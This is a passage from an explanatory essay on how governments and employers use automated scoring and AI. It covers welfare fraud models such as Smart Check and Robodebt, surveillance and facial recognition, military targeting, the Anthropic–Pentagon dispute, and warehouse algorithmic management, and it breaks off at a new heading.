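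Managers can make a larger share of flags correct by raising the cut-off. If the higher cut-off caught 50% of fraudulent claimants and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, the city would have 1,000 correct flags and 1,960 wrong ones. About a third of its flags would be right, but it would miss 1,000 fraudulent claimants instead of 400. The better cut-off depends on what a flag leads to, since a 14% chance of fraud might justify a phone call but hardly justifies withholding someone's rent money.

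Welfare offices can also improve their apparent hit rate by looking for something more common than fraud. More than half of the files used to train Smart Check were labelled "investigation-worthy", although only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The label also covered significant errors other than fraud, and the city admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement.

### How checking produces its own evidence

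The example above assumes that the city knows who is committing fraud. In practice it knows only whom it has caught, which depends on whom it investigated.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 claimants and the same 2% rate of fraud. The office checks 1,000 people at random in North and 3,000 in South, and every check detects any fraud. It finds 20 cases in North and 60 in South. Recorded fraud is now 0.2% of claimants in North and 0.6% in South, so a model trained to predict recorded fraud will give people in South higher scores. If managers respond by making all 4,000 of next year's checks in South, they will find 80 cases there and none in North, and the records will seem to justify their decision.

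Dividing by the number of checks instead of the number of claimants removes this error, since the rate is then 2% in both districts. Smart Check avoided the simplest form of the error by learning only from people the city had investigated. But investigators had not chosen those people at random, and dividing by checks doesn't correct for investigators searching harder or judging more harshly in one district. The best remedy is to check some people at random every year, which means investigating people whom nobody suspects.

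Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, described a related problem in *Automating Inequality* (2018), the best-known early book to argue that such systems punish the poor. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scored reports of child neglect using records from public services. These records showed when parents had used public drug treatment or mental-health care, but not when they had paid for private care.

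Eubanks calls the result a "digital poorhouse", after the institutions that once confined people who asked for relief. Her argument also covers systems that don't use AI. In Indiana, one of her main cases, the state replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online forms, and treated a missing document as a failure to cooperate. Refusals soared, although the system used no predictive model. McQuillan later extends the same complaint to deep learning in his theory of bureaucracy, so it matters how much of the damage in the best-documented scandals came from prediction.

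### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays part of many parents' childcare costs. To decide which claims to check, it used a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines this model in detail. One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", which gave people of other nationalities higher scores. Amnesty called this racial profiling, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported.

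Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Many fell into debt and some into poverty. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

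That spread of blame matters because the model explains only part of the harm. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Until 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the tax office's reading of the law, under which parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the cost could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The model helped to determine which families came under suspicion, but the repayment rule determined how badly they suffered and would also have ruined families picked by an official. Without the model, there would still have been a scandal, though probably with different victims and perhaps fewer of them.

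### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government looked for people it had overpaid in benefits through a scheme called Robodebt, which involved no prediction. The government compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, it often divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then stops and claims benefits for the other six, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and to owe a debt. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford made this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially likely to be affected by this error because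 the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

A welfare office would ordinarily have to prove that it had overpaid someone before recovering the money, but Robodebt made recipients prove that they owed nothing. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people and notes that data the departments already held contradicted the scheme's assumption that incomes were steady.

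In July 2023 a royal commission called Australia's Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. *Robodebt victims share in millions...* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, and that some of the people it pursued went without food or died by suicide.

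Machine learning caused none of this. The lawyer Raymond Sun observed in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system", and anyone can do its arithmetic on paper. But automation let the government send out hundreds of thousands of demands without paying anyone to examine each case. A caseworker who asked the student when she had worked would have found the mistake quickly.

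Critics who cite Robodebt as an AI scandal are therefore wrong about the technique, but the case still supports a more careful version of their argument. Automated accusation is dangerous when it takes little effort and the accused must disprove it, and machine learning makes it easy in many more areas, including ones where no simple rule exists. Errors are also harder to find in a model. Anyone who read the averaging rule could see why it was wrong, but a score built from 15 features has no single false step to identify.

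### Two kinds of fairness in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's designers knew about the childcare scandal and left nationality out of Smart Check, but the same results could still look unfair to either group.

The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. By this measure, which the city adopted, the model was worse for non-Dutch applicants. But it was worse for Dutch applicants when measured by the share of flags that were mistaken. Among flagged applicants, 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing to warrant investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch.

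Both findings are correct because the two groups had different recorded rates of error. The figures Lighthouse published imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and about 47% of the Dutch were labelled in the city's records as worth investigating. When the rates differ like this, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another, as happened when the city reweighted its training data. To choose between the measures, the city had to decide which kind of mistake was worse.

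In internal tests the reweighted model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it lost that advantage and no longer treated nationalities evenly. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse also found that reweighting had widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not examined.

The excess of flags suggests that the cut-off was too low, and Lighthouse thinks a higher one would have solved that problem. The new bias against Dutch applicants is harder to explain, and the team wanted about another 12 months to work on it. Groot Wassink, the official responsible, refused, and later said he would have found a heavily biased pilot very difficult to justify. The pilot shows that a model can pass its fairness test on past applications and fail on new ones, which is a serious problem for any government that relies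 on testing before launch. However, one short pilot cannot show that a fair welfare score is impossible.

### Are caseworkers any better?

Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, even though it had measured bias in their work too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

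Events at the UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, strengthen the objection. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis of 1,682 fraud files. In one region, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of those in the files but received 74% of the fines, and in another district they paid 98% of the total. The analysis does not establish that the two groups had broken the same rules, but staff also described openly racist remarks in the unit. Mariëtte Patijn, an opposition MP, recalled the childcare scandal and said that this time the cause was "the UWV's own people", not a system selecting wrongly by accident.

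The usual argument for scores is that their bias is easier to find. Anton van den Hengel, a professor, told an Australian Senate inquiry that it is possible to get a true answer about bias from a machine but not from a human. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* reports his evidence along with a reply from a national research centre on the subject, which said that controlling bias in a system's output has not yet proved effective. Amsterdam's experience supports both claims, because outsiders could measure the model's bias in detail but the city could not get rid of it.

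But authorities have to choose to check for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Bias can also be measured without a model. The UWV's analysts found the pattern in human decisions by sorting files by surname. The board had their report from December 2025, but nobody carried out the further research it recommended.

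Privacy law is another obstacle, because an auditor may need to know people's ethnic background. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority accepted that the tax office may, in exceptional cases, use such sensitive data to check for discrimination. That should make audits of models and staff easier.

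A biased model affects every applicant in the city rather than just the people one official handles, though it is also easier to change one model than 600 investigators. Scores therefore seem likely to do better than caseworkers where an office tests them on live cases and is willing to switch them off, and worse where it isn't. Amsterdam was willing to switch its model off, but the Australian government persisted with Robodebt for almost three years after heavy public criticism began.

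### Bans, reviews and new trials

A Dutch state commission set up after the childcare scandal advised public bodies in June 2026 to end data-driven profiling, because selecting people by postcode, education or income can lead to prohibited discrimination. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that the commission cited the student finance agency, whose fraud checks had fallen mainly on students with a migration background. A week later, Amnesty International called for a legal ban and for public bodies to stop using such systems in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, finds the question of a ban difficult and suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that governments might do better to prevent fraud.

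Australia chose to regulate automation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain in plain language how the process works, and that independent experts be able to examine the algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. Carney judges that Australia has since restored adequate ways for individuals to correct errors but has neglected ways to prevent harm across whole systems.

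In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's assurance that staff will make all the decisions. That would rule out automatic debts like Robodebt's, but claimants would still face reviews. In the invented city, careful officers could clear all 9,800 honest people the model flagged, but only after investigating each of them. Whether the British model is an improvement depends on how many honest people it selects compared with the method it replaces, and individual appeals will not reveal that number.

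## How AI extends surveillance and armed force

Smart Check scored only people who had applied for welfare. Cameras and linked databases let governments sort people without their having applied for anything, and some of the agencies that use these tools can arrest, deport or kill.

### From a research paper to a police contract

A university team might develop a way to recognise the same pedestrian in footage from two different cameras. A company might then improve the method, cite the team's paper in a patent and sell the software to shopping centres, and a police force might ask for a version that covers a whole city. Police contracts can be very large. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes how a municipal police department in China's Heilongjiang Province ordered a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people in August 2018.

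To measure how often vision research takes this route, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers that a leading computer-vision conference published between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them, for a 2025 study in *Nature*. Five times as many papers contributed to surveillance-related patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the journal's press release.

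The team also read a random sample of 100 papers and patents and coded by hand the kind of data each one extracted. They did this partly because authors in the field often write "object" when they mean a person, as the team explained in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. In the sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Some dealt with faces and limbs, others with people shopping or gathering, and others with the homes, streets and offices that people use.

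Scimex went further in its headline for the release, claiming that "most computer-vision research is for spying on people". But software that detects pedestrians so that a driverless car can avoid them also extracts data about humans. A patent may cover something nobody builds, and some of the fivefold growth must come from the growth of the conference itself. The study gives good evidence that the field is mostly about people and that its work often reaches companies interested in surveillance, but it does not establish how many of the patents led to a purchase.

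The two camps were less separate in this work than one would expect from their manifestos. Kalluri held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which has also been one of the largest funders of work on existential risk, and the team thanked Timnit Gebru for comments.

### What AI changes about watching

A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of footage a day. Watching all of it live, with one person per screen, would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so nobody sees most of it. Software can search all of it for one face or one car. High labour costs used to limit surveillance even where the law did not, and that limit is disappearing. Employers save on labour in the same way when they monitor staff with software.

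AI also saves armies labour. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses the Maven Smart System, which applies computer vision to drone and satellite images. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that, by the corps's own comparison, about 20 people using the system could match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

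AI also makes it easier to join records from different offices. A tax office may have someone's old address, a health programme may have the new one, and a number-plate reader may have recorded where their car was last night. Software can match these records, even when a name is misspelled, and combine them into one file. A model can then rank the files, so that officers start with a list of names and places, which investigators call leads.

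Leads can go wrong for the same reason that most fraud flags can. If police search those 30 million faces for someone who is not among them, and the software wrongly matches one face in a million, it will return about 30 innocent people. Careful officers would rule them all out, but Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a mistaken match and later paid him $300,000.

Much of the data comes from companies. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the standard account in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that technology companies record more about their users than their services require and use the extra data to predict behaviour. They sell these predictions to advertisers and others who want to influence what people do. The companies she describes want profit rather than obedience, but police can often buy the same location records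 as advertisers. Her evidence that companies collect the data is stronger than her evidence that they can use it to influence people.

### Protest and facial recognition in China

The best causal evidence that AI surveillance strengthens a government comes from a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja and three fellow economists. They combined 9,267 episodes of local unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local police bought.

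They first found that when unrest in a prefecture, a unit below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The unrest may not have caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for equipment.

To deal with this, the economists used local weather, such as thunder and rain, to help predict whether a prefecture would have unrest on days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China. Police have no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition months after a thunderstorm, so purchases that follow weather-driven unrest are probably a response to the unrest. This method gave a larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38, but the result depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data. Across 100 divisions, the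 median was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison.

The economists then tested whether the technology reduces unrest. They compared how strongly the same unrest-prone weather affected prefectures with different stocks of AI. Simply comparing levels of unrest would have been misleading, since police buy AI where they expect trouble. Where police had an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, it raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. The estimated reduction was half where police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

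Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run prefectures might both buy more technology and have less unrest.

The finding about suppression is less secure than the finding about purchases. The stock of AI, unlike the weather, was not close to random. The estimated reduction in unrest is also imprecise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions, and only at the 10% level in the other two. The economists also count reports of unrest rather than unrest itself, though they argue that Chinese censors have mostly allowed reports of local unrest, and they got similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

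Police forces that had bought AI hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs, which fits the idea that software replaces the labour of watching. Suppliers whose first government contract came from police in a place with recent unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including commercial products, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts therefore lead to new products as well as resulting from them.

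This study supports the claim that AI favours the powerful, which critics tend to conflate with other claims, but it covers only one technique in one autocracy. The effect could be smaller in a country where courts can exclude evidence and voters can remove the officials who bought the cameras.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Palantir, an American company whose software combines an organisation's records, has supplied Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with its case-management system since 2014. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay it about $30 million for a new system, ImmigrationOS. The contract covers choosing whom to arrest, managing cases through to deportation and tracking people who leave on their own.

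In January 2026, 404 Media used an ICE user guide and an officer's sworn testimony to describe ELITE, another Palantir tool. It shows officers a map of possible targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

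The guide and the testimony are good evidence of what ELITE does, but they do not show how many arrests began with it or how often its addresses were wrong. Critics also allege that it leads ICE to raid whole neighbourhoods. The officer described preferring areas where the map showed many possible targets, but one officer's account cannot show how common this is.

ICE's defenders can reply that Congress gave the agency the job of deporting people, and that with more accurate addresses, officers go to the wrong home less often. Palantir says that its customers control their own data and that its software logs who views it. That log protects people only if someone outside the agency can inspect it.

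The harder objection is that patients gave the addresses to get medical care, and some may avoid a clinic if they think ICE will see the form. In December 2025 a federal judge in California let the government share basic details such as addresses with ICE, but continued to block the sharing of more sensitive records from the states that had sued. American law also restricts agencies less when they buy data than when they seize it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations from a phone company, but it did not decide whether an agency may buy similar data from a broker.

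The European Union's AI Act goes further. It bans building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and lets police use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing child. These exceptions reflect the strongest argument for the technology, since a parent whose child has disappeared in a crowd would want every camera searched.

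### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli military system, has become critics' main example of AI in targeting. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on his interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, often checking only that the person was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

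The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides accept that the system exists and holds intelligence on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it identified militants and how carefully people checked the targets. If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the figures do not show how many of them the army attacked.

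The officers also said that commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a claim the military disputes. If commanders did set that limit, their decision probably mattered at least as much as the software, which would have multiplied its effects by supplying names faster.

Supporters of military AI argue that software can check a target against more records than a tired analyst can, and so could spare civilians. It could, but only if commanders use the time they save for checking rather than for more strikes. Whatever tools attackers use, the laws of war require them to distinguish fighters from civilians and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. American policy also requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.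 A rule that only requires a human to approve each strike would do little if approval takes 20 seconds.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in various operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused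 on the 26th.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, but that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received that label before.

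The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

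The appeal depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that motive was irrelevant, and that the risk could come from "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said in dissent that the law was about deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a risk. These passages appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

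At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had also worried about the models themselves. Judge Gregory Katsas called them unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Critics usually object to a model's opacity on behalf of the people it is used to judge, but these judges counted it in favour of the state.

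Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

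### Does the state or the company hold the power?

So far the state has had more leverage than AI companies. In June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling or changing a model that the armed forces rely on unless the government approved. That same month the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to its chief technology officer. Constantin (2026) reports all this in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

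Anthropic could withhold its own product but could not stop the Pentagon from buying another. A supplier's refusal matters much more when no rival's model is nearly as good, or when all the leading suppliers refuse together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but they acted in a personal capacity and could not bind their employers.

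Anthropic still had some power, since the Pentagon would have had little reason to fight its terms if they had no practical effect. The government treated the company's continuing ability to influence its models as a danger, and needed months to replace them. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's leaders as they can a president, and Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, makes the democratic case against such power. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

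That argument is strongest where the law already sets good limits and weaker for mass surveillance. "Any lawful use" includes whatever legislators and courts have not yet restricted, and laws written when surveillance was expensive may permit much of it now that it is cheap. The designation also went beyond a refusal to buy. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If suppliers cannot refuse, a leader who wanted to use AI to seize power would face one fewer obstacle.

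European law would not settle the question either, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. As Constantin points out, a European company that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract. The parties to a contract choose whom it protects, so some people may be left out. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered Americans but not the foreigners whom American intelligence agencies mostly watch.

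## How employers use AI to direct and discipline workers

Unlike people watched by the police, workers have signed a contract with the employer who watches them. But a contract for an eight-hour shift doesn't specify how much work the employer will get out of those hours. Managers were trying to control that long before they had computers, and some critics argue that computing, and later AI, grew out of those efforts.

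### Babbage and the hairdressers

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed the first programmable computer, also wrote a guide to factories, *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Adam Smith had already explained that people work faster when each of them repeats a single task. Babbage added that dividing a job also lets the owner pay skilled wages only for the parts that need skill. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a craftsman at £30 an hour and eight need only a labourer at £12. If the craftsman does everything, the job costs £300. If the owner divides it, it costs £156, even though nobody works faster.

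Harry Braverman, an American socialist and former coppersmith, called this the "Babbage principle" and built on it in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers under capitalism separate planning work from doing it. They study how skilled people do a job, write the method down and hand it back as instructions. Someone who only follows instructions costs less, is easier to replace and can't easily hide how long the job takes. Later scholars accepted that this happens but doubted it was the general trend. Andrew Friedman pointed out in 1977 that employers often give more freedom to the workers they most depend on. New machines have also created skilled occupations, such as programming, as well as destroying others.

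Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, connects Babbage's factory theories with his calculating engines in her May 2023 essay *Origin Stories*. She credits McQuillan as one of the few others to make this connection. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables and could not find enough mathematicians. He had a handful of experts write the instructions and gave the simplest sums to 60 to 80 clerks, many of them hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers in the Revolution. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the clerks' share, which a machine could do because de Prony had already broken the work into steps that needed no judgement.

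This part of the history is well documented, partly in Babbage's own words. Whittaker's reading of the engine as a device for watching its operator is more doubtful. She points out that Babbage insisted that the machine print its results as it went, which would have recorded the operator's mistakes. But he also had an ordinary reason to want a printer, because clerks and typesetters introduced errors when they copied tables, and wrong navigational tables wrecked ships.

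Whittaker also traces these methods of control back to slavery. Planters in the West Indies divided tasks, fixed the pace and recorded each enslaved person's output before most factories did so as rigorously, and their management guides circulated among British capitalists. She warns that there is "no easy equivalence" between plantation slavery and factory work, and admits that Babbage wrote much less about slavery than about British workers. Her evidence that Babbage drew on the plantations is thin. He recommended similar records and cited an article about the slave trade, but neither shows where he got his method. Caitlin Rosenthal, a historian Whittaker relies on, has said she found no simple path from planters' account books to modern spreadsheets. Babbage's influence on modern computers is also disputed, because he completed neither of his engines and most of the engineers who built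 electronic computers in the 1940s drew little directly from his work.

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli extends the argument to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), claiming that AI imitates the way people organise work, not the brain. On his account, employers divide a task among people and measure it, then engineers build a machine that reproduces the pattern. He applies this even to the perceptron, an early neural network of the 1950s, which he sees as automating the work of recognising things. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, presented it as a model of the brain. Pasquinelli can reply that an inventor's intentions don't settle what a machine does in an economy, but then his claim is about how people use AI, not what it is.

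Some current products fit Braverman's theory very well. In a 2025 paper, Danielle Li and two other economists studied an assistant that suggested replies to 5,172 customer-support agents. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so in effect it passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else. Agents solved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained far more, and the most experienced agents gained little. The company had turned its best workers' skill into a tool it could give to beginners, much as Braverman described. But the novices' jobs also improved. Customers treated them more politely, and fewer novices quit.

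### From a scan to a dismissal

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. In a warehouse, it usually begins with a hand-held scanner. Each time a worker collecting orders scans an item, the scanner records what it was, where she found it and when. The software uses these records to calculate how many items she collects an hour and how long she pauses between them.

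The managers then choose a target, which might be a fixed number or a comparison with her colleagues. Under a simple hypothetical rule, the software warns the slowest 5% each week and recommends dismissing anyone with three warnings in 12 weeks. The warehouse's 1,000 workers would then receive 50 warnings every week, however fast they worked. Because that total is fixed, anyone who speeds up to avoid a warning makes one more likely for someone else. Even if all the workers were equally good and came last only through bad luck, such as a blocked aisle or a run of heavy boxes, about 20 of them would collect three warnings in any 12 weeks.

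Documents that The Verge published in 2019 show that Amazon used such a system at a Baltimore warehouse. Amazon dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in roughly a year, and its lawyer wrote that software generated the warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the software. The idle-time records that led the French regulator to fine Amazon came from the same kind of scanner.

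Delivery apps use other measurements, such as how often a courier accepts orders, how late the food arrives and how many stars customers give. A courier with poor figures may get worse orders instead of a warning, and "deactivation", which locks the courier out of the app, replaces dismissal. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make the decision to deactivate. Supervisors in Baltimore also had the power to decide, but as with military targeting, that power means little if the human has no time to look into the case.

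Software can time every worker for the whole shift, whereas a manager with a stopwatch could time only a few at once, and they could see him doing it. As in Amsterdam's welfare office, discretion moves to whoever sets the cut-off, in this case for an acceptable pace. A foreman who knew that someone had a bad back could overlook a slow week, but a company-wide cut-off applies regardless.

### How common it is

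The best figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 kinds of tool. Some give workers instructions, such as work schedules. Others monitor workers, tracking their speed, location or tone on phone calls, for example. Others evaluate workers, including by ranking them or penalising poor work.

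| Share of managers whose firm has such a tool | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries, average | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) called these adoption rates alarming in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*. The rates are less alarming than they look, because a company counts as an adopter if it draws up its rota by computer, and many of the tools contain no AI. Only 14% of managers across all six countries reported a tool for sanctioning poor performance, while 23% reported one for rewarding good performance. But in the United States, more than three-quarters of managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 tools. Some may have overstated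 their firm's use, but even a much lower figure would mean that monitoring by software is normal in American workplaces.

Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools reported at least one problem with them, according to the OECD. Of all users, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% thought it did too little to protect workers' health. The tools are meant to help managers, so their answers probably don't exaggerate the problems, and workers might report more.

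### Injuries, pay and productivity

In December 2024 a US Senate committee published an account of Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study from 2020. The study's team found that people who worked faster were injured more often, and proposed easing discipline for missed speed targets. The committee said senior managers rejected the proposal. Amazon replied that the study's analysis was faulty and that the committee had relied on outdated documents.

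Independent researchers have found more mixed results. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the warehouses with robots, and minor injuries were about 77% higher. The robots bring shelves to workers who stand in place, which spares them long walks and heavy loads. The workers then repeat the same reach hundreds of times an hour, at a pace the system sets. An employer could keep the robots and lower the pace, so the minor injuries partly result from a management decision.

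Software can also set pay. In a 2025 study, Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber began setting the fare and the driver's payment separately for each trip in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and most of these drivers earned less per hour. Uber disputed the figures, and 258 volunteers may not be typical. But outsiders could calculate the figures only after the drivers had requested their own data from Uber and pooled it, which supports the critics' view that such systems give managers knowledge that workers lack.

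The arguments for these tools are efficiency and consistency. In the OECD survey, 60% of the managers who used them said their own decisions had improved, mostly because they had more information and could decide faster. Software that applies one rule to everyone might also stop a supervisor from giving friends the easy shifts. American managers tended to think the tools reduced bias, but managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or an increase.

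The evidence on AI in companies more generally is modest so far. Genre and Parpais (2026) report for the Banque de France, France's central bank, that 31% of firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Statistics Canada linked higher productivity at Canadian firms with AI to their wider investment in innovation, so AI may not explain the whole difference. The customer-support study is better evidence because it followed the same workers before and after they received the tool. It also shows that an employer can use software to make people more productive without threatening them. Productivity figures alone are not enough to identify such employers, because a warehouse that frightens people into hurrying will also report more items per hour.

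### Who labels the data

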